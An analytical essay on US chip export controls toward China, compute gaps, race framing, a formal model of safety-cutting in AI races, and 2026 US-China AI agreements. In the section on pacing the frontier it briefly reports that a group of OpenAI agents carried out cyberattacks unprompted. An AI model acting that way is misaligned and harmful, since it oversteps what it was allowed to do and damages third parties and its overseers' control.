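Huang has said that about half the world's AI researchers are in China and that it would be a mistake not to have them build on American technology (Fortune, 2025). He wants an "American tech stack" to become the world standard (Notebookcheck). The think tank ITIF (2025) agrees that China's military should not get advanced chips, but argues that American technology companies cannot earn enough at home to pay for each new generation of products.

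Nvidia's interest is obvious, and Huang has a personal one. He owned about 3.61% of the company when he resigned in November 2026, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (The Straits Times, 2026). *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Nvidia set up a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls during the 11 days before his reinstatement. The committee may improve compliance, but Nvidia still earns the same from legal sales.

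### How far compute limits Chinese developers

According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese AI companies say that a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints, and they blame export controls for it. An executive at one large cloud company said that supplying controlled American chips to China would have a "huge, really huge" effect. These executives have a motive to stress the shortage because they want to buy more chips. But they are more believable because they are contradicting the official line that the controls are futile.

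The most recent evidence is a Reuters report of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, in November. Two people familiar with the matter said it had fallen behind schedule, and one of them partly blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new limits on renting chips abroad could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

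Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. Reuters' sources said the company expected this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) says Kimi K4 would then not appear until mid-2027. It also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3.

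All of this comes from anonymous insiders, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. The rule on remote access was only a week old, so the sources were predicting its effects. The one delay that had already happened was due at least partly to distillation safeguards, and developers miss release dates for many ordinary reasons. Moonshot's figure assumes a complete loss of overseas compute, but the rule still lets data centres rent smaller amounts to Chinese customers without a licence.

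Z.ai and Moonshot are also adapting. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights that the company says performs like models about three to four times its size. Moonshot has reportedly begun to distil Google's and Meta's models now that OpenAI and Anthropic have blocked it (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

If the prediction about Moonshot is right, the effect would be noticeable but not crippling. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best American model when its weights came out. A model that starts two months behind will be eight months behind by the time it is replaced if its successor takes six months, and 14 months behind if its successor takes a year. Its average lag would be five months in the first case and eight in the second. China's overall lag would grow less than Moonshot's, because other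 Chinese developers would release models in between.

Some people concluded from DeepSeek's R1 that clever engineering could replace compute, an argument Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* examined soon after the model came out. Anthropic argues that efficient methods multiply compute rather than replace it. If a new method halves the computing needed for a task, a Chinese developer with 1,000 chips can do the work of 2,000, but an American one with 5,000 can do the work of 10,000, so the gap is still fivefold. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so its rivals can use them too. Finding better methods also takes experiments, which need chips.

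Still, a shortage of chips has delayed Chinese developers less than the gap in compute alone would suggest. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, who compiled the data on AI supercomputers, found that the performance of the leading systems doubled about every nine months. At that rate, a country with a fifth of its rival's compute would be about 21 months behind if nothing else mattered. China's actual lag on most tests is three to eight months. Rented chips, efficient methods and distillation may all have helped to narrow the gap. In July, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put the American lead at six to nine months and said that it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Nobody outside the companies can check how much of the difference is due to distillation.

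Limited compute holds Chinese developers back, but less than their share of the world's chips suggests. Assuming the nine-month doubling time, doubling the compute gap would add about nine months to their lag, or less if they found new ways to compensate.

### Huawei's output and the chokepoints

Huawei is China's most important alternative to Nvidia. Its chips will provide only 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis of the two companies' plans cited by Anthropic. The percentage would halve if Huawei's output stayed level while Nvidia's doubled, so the drop does not mean that Huawei will make fewer chips. The comparison also leaves out other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon, and Google's and Amazon's own chips.

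David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR still trails the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. A data centre can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, which uses more electricity. China has plenty of electricity, but it also has to make the extra chips.

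Memory is a particular difficulty. No Chinese company makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026). Huawei ships the memory under its own brand but does not name the source, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it can keep up the supply. In September the Russian news site CNews reported that Chinese manufacturers had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50%, and that rising memory costs were hindering Chinese alternatives.

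Chinese chips are nevertheless taking over the home market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies were set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to reach that 90% share. This forecast and Huawei's 2% could both be true, because a company can have most of a market that is short of chips. Figures for chips bought in China also leave out those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

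American and allied companies hold the main chokepoints in chips, but China has its own elsewhere. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares China with the G7 countries and their partners in eight areas. China dominates raw materials and connected devices and leads in energy. The G7 group dominates semiconductors, cloud computing and digital services, and has a slight edge in connectivity. Rhodium rates the two sides as level in AI models, although the test results show China behind.

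The evidence supports the claim that China cannot replace American chips by 2028. The evidence that it will still be unable to in the early 2030s is much weaker, because a forecast of Huawei's output that far ahead depends on factories and machines that do not yet exist.

### What American companies have lost

Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that the share fell to about 50% between 2021, when Joe Biden became president, and May 2025. Beijing later discouraged companies from buying the H20, so American rules do not account for the whole loss.

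TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero* reports that $17 billion in Chinese revenue is at risk, about what Nvidia earned in China in its 2025 fiscal year. Nvidia now takes in that much in two weeks. The $17 billion figure understates the loss, because the Chinese market would have grown. China provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025, and the same share would now be worth roughly $17 billion a quarter.

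That is a lot of money, but there is little sign that Nvidia needs it to fund research. Its revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2027 was $115.8 billion, about twice what it was a year earlier, even though almost no chips went to Chinese data centres. If Nvidia can also sell every chip its suppliers make, each chip sold to Alibaba leaves one fewer for American companies. Extra Chinese orders would then raise Nvidia's prices more than its output.

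ITIF's argument applies better to the makers of chipmaking machines. The House committee found that China's $38 billion of equipment purchases in 2024 made up about 39% of the five largest toolmakers' sales. No other country could easily replace that much demand. But China would need these companies' machines to stop depending on American chips, so the sales would help fund American research while weakening that dependence.

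### Whether Beijing would accept dependence

The dependence strategy works only if China buys American chips, but Beijing has let few of the licensed H200s into the mainland. The Chinese government can thus block the strategy at customs, even when the United States allows the sales.

Beijing's refusal also supports part of Huang's argument that giving up such a large market speeds up China's move to self-sufficiency (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*). Chinese officials seem to share his view that Nvidia's chips would take business from Huawei, because they would otherwise have less reason to keep the chips out. The executive who called the effect of American chips "huge" dismissed the worry that imports would slow self-sufficiency. The executive may have been right if Huawei cannot meet demand, since a company could then buy every chip Huawei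 had to offer and still need Nvidia's.

Anthropic points out that China's chip programme began before the American controls did. The government set up its main chip investment fund in 2014 and launched the industrial plan Made in China 2025 a year later. This is good evidence that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway, but it doesn't show that the controls made no difference. ITIF notes that TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910 in 2019. After American rules cut off that supply, Huawei took its orders to SMIC, which gave SMIC the kind of demanding customer that helps a foundry improve.

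Chinese developers still depend on American chips, despite Nvidia's zero share. The insiders say Moonshot relied on rented Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3 and would need them for K4. Code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, needs reworking before it runs well on Huawei's chips, so renting Nvidia chips abroad ties developers to American systems much as buying them would.

Renting also gives Washington more leverage than selling does, because access is easier to withdraw than a chip that has already been sold. But the threat to cut off supply works best if the United States rarely carries it out, and American policy on chips for China has changed direction several times since 2025. After the H20 ban in April of that year, every Chinese buyer knew that Washington could stop a permitted chip at short notice, and a company that expects to lose its supplier has reason to pay extra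 for a substitute.

### Controls and Chinese innovation

People who think the controls have backfired often mean that the controls pushed Chinese developers to innovate. The Cipher Brief accepts that the controls bought time but argues that they also produced a rival system of innovation beyond Western influence. Jin and colleagues looked for evidence of this on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted forks, the copies developers make of a project to use or change it, before and after major American policy announcements.

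Around these announcements, forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones, a difference of about one fork per project every seven and a half weeks. This gap was largest around export controls that directly limited access to chips. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and retraining only a few of their weights.

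Jin and colleagues describe these changes as associated with the controls and do not claim to prove that the controls caused them. The shift in research may also reflect the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two months after the controls began, which set off a rush into language models in both countries. Developers everywhere also want to cut their computing bills. The timing of the forks is harder to explain in these ways, because the response was much stronger in China than in the United States. However, copying a project shows interest in it and does not show that the copy led to a successful invention.

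Even if the controls did cause all of this, they may still have worked. A chip shortage gives developers more reason to use chips efficiently but leaves them fewer to work with, and the officials in charge of the controls care about the combined effect. Chinese models improved under the controls, but they might have improved faster without them. None of this evidence can show how far Moonshot or DeepSeek would have got with unlimited Nvidia chips.

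### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how each approach would change the compute gap. The gap here is total compute in the United States divided by the total available to Chinese firms, including compute they rent abroad.

In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American computing power, but only through the big American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, crack down on smuggling and withdraw the licences for the H200. In both scenarios, Rhodium assumes that the United States stops smuggling and unregulated rental, because neither policy would be coherent otherwise. It also tests each policy under two growth rates for China's own chip production.

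The figures in brackets convert Rhodium's ratios into Chinese compute for every 100 units in the United States:

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | 7x (14) | 5x (20) | 3x (33) |
| Strict enforcement | 12x (8) | 17x (6) | 5x (20) |

The strict measures double the 2027 gap, which would otherwise be about 6x. After that, the gap under strict enforcement depends mostly on how fast Chinese chip production grows. The 17x and 5x outcomes assume the same policy and differ only in that growth.

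The converted figures show why the range is so wide. Fast growth in chip production adds 13 or 14 units to China's total under either policy. That increases the total by two-thirds under the transactional policy, from 20 units to 33, but more than triples it under strict enforcement, from 6 to 20. American policy matters about as much as Chinese production, since access to American chips also adds 13 or 14 units at either rate of growth. This comparison assumes that the United States has the same amount of compute in both scenarios.

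Rhodium's numbers can also be used to test the claim that controls backfire. If Huang is completely right that strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly and American sales keep it slow, the gap in 2027 is 12x under strict enforcement and 7x under the transactional policy, and in 2030 it is 5x under either. Even on this assumption, the one most favourable to Huang, denial does not leave the United States with a smaller gap by 2030.

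But 5x would be less comfortable for Washington under strict enforcement than under the transactional policy. With the transactional policy, Chinese companies would rent much of their compute from American firms that could cut them off. With strict enforcement, they would get most of it from Chinese chips, which American controls could no longer reach and whose production might keep growing after 2030. American firms would also have lost several years of sales.

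The estimates are only as reliable as the forecasts of Chinese chip production behind them. However, a separate study cited by Anthropic came close to the strict scenario's figure for 2027. It found that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened access. Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two scenarios is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of Trump's advisers will stop Washington from committing to either.

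### When the lead would matter

Denial brings its benefits early and its drawbacks grow later, so the choice depends heavily on when AI becomes decisive. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* also identifies predictions about timing as the main point of dispute. Anthropic expects AI to transform economies and armies by about 2028. If recursive self-improvement begins around then and gives the leader a lasting advantage, a 12x gap in 2027 matters a great deal, and Chinese factories that open in 2030 will be too late. Some supporters of denial add that the United States could safely slow its own development only if China slowed down too.

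Jeffrey Ding criticised Anthropic's paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He notes that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive was predicting transformative AI for 2026 or 2027, and that the date has moved to 2028. Ding's history of great powers supports a slower view. He found that electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the risk of creating an independent Chinese chip industry matters more relative to a brief gain in 2027. Ding also doubts that China would make better use of equally good models, since its businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

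Ding is persuasive on how slowly whole economies change, but less so on cybersecurity, where AI has spread quickly. Using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed more security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026 than in all of 2025. A hostile intelligence service could presumably have found uses for the model just as fast. A lead of several months therefore has some value even if AI takes decades to transform factories, though preserving it would not justify every control. It is a stronger reason to deny China chips for a model that finds dangerous security flaws than chips for a shopping assistant, but the same chips can serve both.

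The case for denial is stronger than the case for dependence until about 2028, mainly because Huawei cannot yet replace American chips and Beijing is refusing the ones that were supposed to keep China dependent. Which case is stronger in the 2030s is much less clear. Renting chips to Chinese developers through American cloud companies would be a reasonable compromise if Washington could trust those companies to report what their customers were training, since Washington could still cut off access. But it would also give Chinese developers the compute they say they lack, at the time supporters of denial think it matters most.

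### Whether allies will keep to the controls

American controls also depend on other governments, which do not always agree with Washington. According to the American Action Forum, US controls have often been stricter than those of Europe and Asia, and foreign companies have filled the gap left by American suppliers. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that refuses a Chinese order bears the whole loss, while all the allies share the security benefit, so each ally has reason to hope that the others' companies will refuse instead.

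Pax Silica is the Trump administration's main attempt to hold the group together. The State Department launched it in December 2025 as a partnership to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration. The Netherlands, home of ASML, attended the founding meeting but did not sign then. The declaration is not a treaty and does not oblige anyone to block a particular sale to China.

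Countries have reasons to join beyond pleasing Washington. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States cannot match China's scale alone, because China has a protected home market and vast factories. Allies that pooled their demand could give a new supplier of minerals or components enough orders to compete with a Chinese one. They would also be less exposed to Chinese restrictions on rare earths, which Beijing could use to punish them for joining.

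Washington has not always made the bargain attractive. In June 2026 it imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, with no exception for citizens of allied countries. In The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, defended the brief restrictions as a way to keep infrastructure safe. An allied government could instead conclude that it may lose access to American AI even if it gives up Chinese sales. The MATCH Act would add to the strain by extending American law to more Dutch and Japanese machines.

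The allies are likely to keep the controls they already have, at least on the most advanced equipment. The Dutch government, for example, has tightened its rules more than once. The allies are less certain to go further and restrict the older machines, spare parts and repairs that keep Chinese factories running. Those sales are worth much more to them and have the greatest effect on how fast China's chip production grows.

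## Whether talk of a race produces one

Supporters of chip controls and supporters of chip sales mostly agree that the United States is racing China, but disagree about how to win. Some critics reject this framing because they think politicians and executives who use it could help start the race they describe.

### How race talk could make itself true

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge made an early version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They treated talk of a race as a danger in its own right, separate from the dangers of running a race or of somebody winning it. Combined with the work of later critics, the argument has five steps:

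1. Leaders in one country say that it is in an AI race and must win.
2. They spend more on AI and restrict what the rival can buy, and regard both as precautions.
3. The rival's leaders see preparations to dominate them and take precautions of their own.
4. The first country's leaders take this response as proof that they were right.
5. Both countries hurry, so developers test less and governments find it harder to agree on limits.

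The two sides' reactions form a security dilemma, like the one Scharre sees in military AI. Such a dilemma can arise without either government wanting a conflict, if neither can tell the other's precautions from hostile preparations. Arbel and Tokson argue that race talk can create such a dilemma, and call it a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it.

Chip policy partly fits this pattern. Washington presents its controls as a defence of national security, but Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back and has responded with controls on rare earths and more support for Chinese chips. American officials then treat the rare-earth controls as a reason to depend less on China.

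But the order of events weakens the critics' case. China set up its main chip fund in 2014, and Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when Beijing published its plan to lead the world by 2030. American politicians did not start the rivalry, although they may have made it worse.

Some people in Chinese companies feel pressure to race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the code that makes models run efficiently on chips. Liu expects AI to match him at this work within a year, but wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because other companies would build the models anyway if he stopped. Competition between companies explains this pressure at least as well as anything American politicians have said.

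### The precipice model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how hostility could make a race more dangerous. In the two-team version, each team's capability, x, is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the higher x − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

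A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if the other team wins safely, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a safe victory by its rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know that one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would also be its expected score. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The follower therefore holds back as long as

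s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that does not tempt the follower to overtake. This level is s = Δ/e, the lead divided by the hostility between the teams, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If hostility rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%, although neither team's capability has changed.

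Now suppose that neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. If both are equally careful, each wins half the time. Adding a little safety, d, then raises a team's expected score by d/2, because it makes the team's own victories safer. It also lowers the team's chance of winning by d/μ, and each lost victory costs it es. The two effects balance when s = μ/(2e), again with a maximum of 1. With μ set to 1, the model gives these chances of disaster, averaged over all possible leads:

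| Hostility (e) | Neither team knows any capabilities | Both teams know both capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |

Hostility raises the risk in both columns. Information also raises it, which is more surprising. Teams that know they are nearly level cut almost all their precautions, but teams without information can't tell when the race is close. Adding teams can also raise the risk. With hostility at 1 and no information, a third team raises it from 50% to 67%. A larger μ lowers the risk because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

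The model shows clearly why a team might knowingly accept a large risk, but it assumes much of what critics of race framing dispute: that only the first AI matters, that every precaution slows a team down, and that the teams cannot make a deal. It also takes hostility as given, so it can't show that speeches increase it. The teams don't have to be countries. A lead of 0.1 over a mildly hostile rival (e = 0.2) produces the same risk as a lead of 0.4 over a very hostile one (e = 0.8), so two American companies that are almost level could endanger everyone even if China were not competing.

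### Race talk in American politics

The most literal American call for a race came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable precedent because fear of a German atomic bomb drove it, yet it continued after American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. The Soviet Union soon had its own bomb.

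The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and compared AI to the space race. Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no finish line comparable to reaching the Moon. The plan called for fewer rules on AI and discouraged states from writing their own. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

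When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the integration of AI into military systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI system may not do what people want. His statement is the clearest evidence for the last step of the self-fulfilling argument, because a senior official openly accepted less safety in exchange for speed. It does not show that the armed forces have fielded any particular system with less testing.

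Companies have used the same argument against state laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring safety testing of the most powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models.

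The race with China is a popular argument against AI regulation in Washington, but it does not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the head of one industry group called "important in the race against China". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and California enacted a narrower safety law, SB 53, that September.

### Who gains from the idea and whether that matters

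Defence contractors have benefited from the idea of a race. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That increase of about 31% a year, before adjusting for inflation, is consistent with the second step of the argument, but a budget request isn't actual spending, and the figures cover only one country.

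People worried about AI safety have also promoted the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, later started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND, which Transformer credits with helping to shape the Biden administration's chip controls. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its own main funder.

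Supporters of race framing reply that a threat can be real even if the people warning of it benefit from doing so, and they are right. China's military wants to use AI, and its intelligence services steal technology. But this threat may justify better security at AI companies, or limits on chip sales, without justifying the repeal of a safety law.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri of Peking University argues that dropping safety rules helps national security only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, if the rules would have slowed development much, and if the lead is worth more than the protection the rules gave. He thinks all three assumptions are false. He is most persuasive on the first, since Chinese developers have repeatedly caught up with American models within months. He is less persuasive on the second, because much of the research he cites on regulation and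 innovation concerns environmental law. The size of the slowdown must also depend on the rule. A six-month ban on training new models would erase most of the American lead, whereas a duty to publish a safety plan would reduce it very little.

### Suspicion of Chinese researchers

Critics also say that race framing turns Chinese people into suspects. If AI is a contest between nations, a Chinese engineer in California can look like an opponent. In 2018 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, called China a "whole-of-society threat", a phrase that does not distinguish the Chinese government from its citizens. The China Initiative began later that year. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America argues that Americans should see China as a society with competing interests and internal debate.

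American companies can lose researchers over the language. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and said that Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40% of the decision. One resignation is weak evidence, but many of the leading researchers in American AI were born in China. The Chinese government may now prevent those who return from leaving again.

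It is hard to say how much of the suspicion comes from talk of an AI race in particular. Wray was speaking about espionage in general, and several of the cases behind that worry were real. Someone who believes in the race could also want to welcome Chinese researchers, because each one who stays in the United States adds to its lead.

### The summits of 2026

Race framing did not prevent the United States and China from reaching some agreement on AI in 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made progress on AI at two of their three meetings that year, and Trump had declared that "whoever wins with AI wins" only weeks before the first agreement.

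After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

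The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American limits on remote access to chips took effect. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum safety guardrails and that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

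| Subject | Month | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | September | Matching statements, with the next session due in November |
| Channel for AI incidents | September | Matching statements that the governments will set one up |
| Military crisis communications | September | An undertaking to sign a memorandum |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | November | A press report of an agreement |
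| Humans in military decisions | November | Bessent's account on television |

Neither government appears to have published a signed agreement on AI. Bessent's account is also ambiguous, since he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement may not require the United States to change anything, since Americans already describe the Maven targeting system as leaving the final decision to a human.

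Xi and President Joe Biden had set a precedent in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 did not prevent that agreement, nor did those of November 2026 prevent the one in Shenzhen.

The strong version of the critics' claim is therefore wrong. There was already good reason to doubt it, because Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, in the middle of a real arms race.

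The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that race framing keeps agreements shallow. Nothing announced in 2026 would make a developer in either country slow down. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have praised AI as a means of competing, which makes bold joint action very difficult. Race talk can also weaken people who favour caution. When the American Action Plan came out during a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant told Sacks that its opening line about "global dominance" made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

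Shallow agreements could result from the difficulty of checking compliance as well as from race talk. Even two friendly governments might struggle to agree on limits they could not check. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, but satellites cannot show what a data centre is training.

### Slowing down while restricting China

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to slow AI development and restrict China at the same time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that summer a large group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks without being asked to. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

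The plan has three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, which Anthropic has already begun to do. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with their governments' help. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with China and other authoritarian states that all sides could verify.

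Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his expectation that these measures will widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomes the new incident channel but still opposes a general pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

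A wider lead would make it easier to slow down. In the second essay Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. American models are ahead by roughly three to eight months on most tests. If the lead is only three months and Chinese developers did not wait too, one 90-day wait could use up all of it. With a lead of a year or more, American companies could wait several times and still be ahead.

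The precipice model gives the same result, since the leader's safety is Δ/e. In the earlier example, with hostility at 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 would let the leader be completely safe. But if the controls also doubled hostility to 1, the chance of disaster would return to 40%. Amodei's case therefore depends on the controls slowing China more than they antagonise it, and nobody has measured the second effect.

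Beijing was annoyed, and its commerce ministry called the first essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. The DeepSeek researcher Liu wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

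In a 2026 letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a policy adviser argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat. That study was about public opinion, however, and Xi agreed to the incident channel less than two weeks after Amodei's essay appeared.

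Critics also point to Anthropic's commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and is winning the commercial race, so a slowdown would suit it. This is a good reason to want somebody other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it doesn't show that a slowdown is a bad idea.

The more serious difficulty is what China would gain from a joint slowdown. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries halve their pace. The gap in ability stays the same, but Chinese developers need 12 months instead of six to reach today's American level. Beijing would be promising to stay behind for longer while American chip controls remained in place. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might well decide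 it had less to lose from a reckless project of its own.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept that China will never sign a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They would have Washington use the controls as a bargaining tool, threatening to throttle China's AI industry unless Beijing agreed to slow down along with the United States. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes a gentler start, with the two governments using their dialogue to define the most urgent dangers and share safety research. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations is sceptical of both kinds of deal, arguing that Beijing is unlikely to make or keep serious commitments on AI safety and that Washington should keep the talks narrow while maintaining strong pressure.

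Goldstein and Salib's approach is more likely than Amodei's to lead to an agreement, because it gives Beijing something to gain by slowing down. But it works only if Washington can relax its controls in return. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make that harder, because the president could not offer Blackwell sales as part of a deal without the power to approve them.
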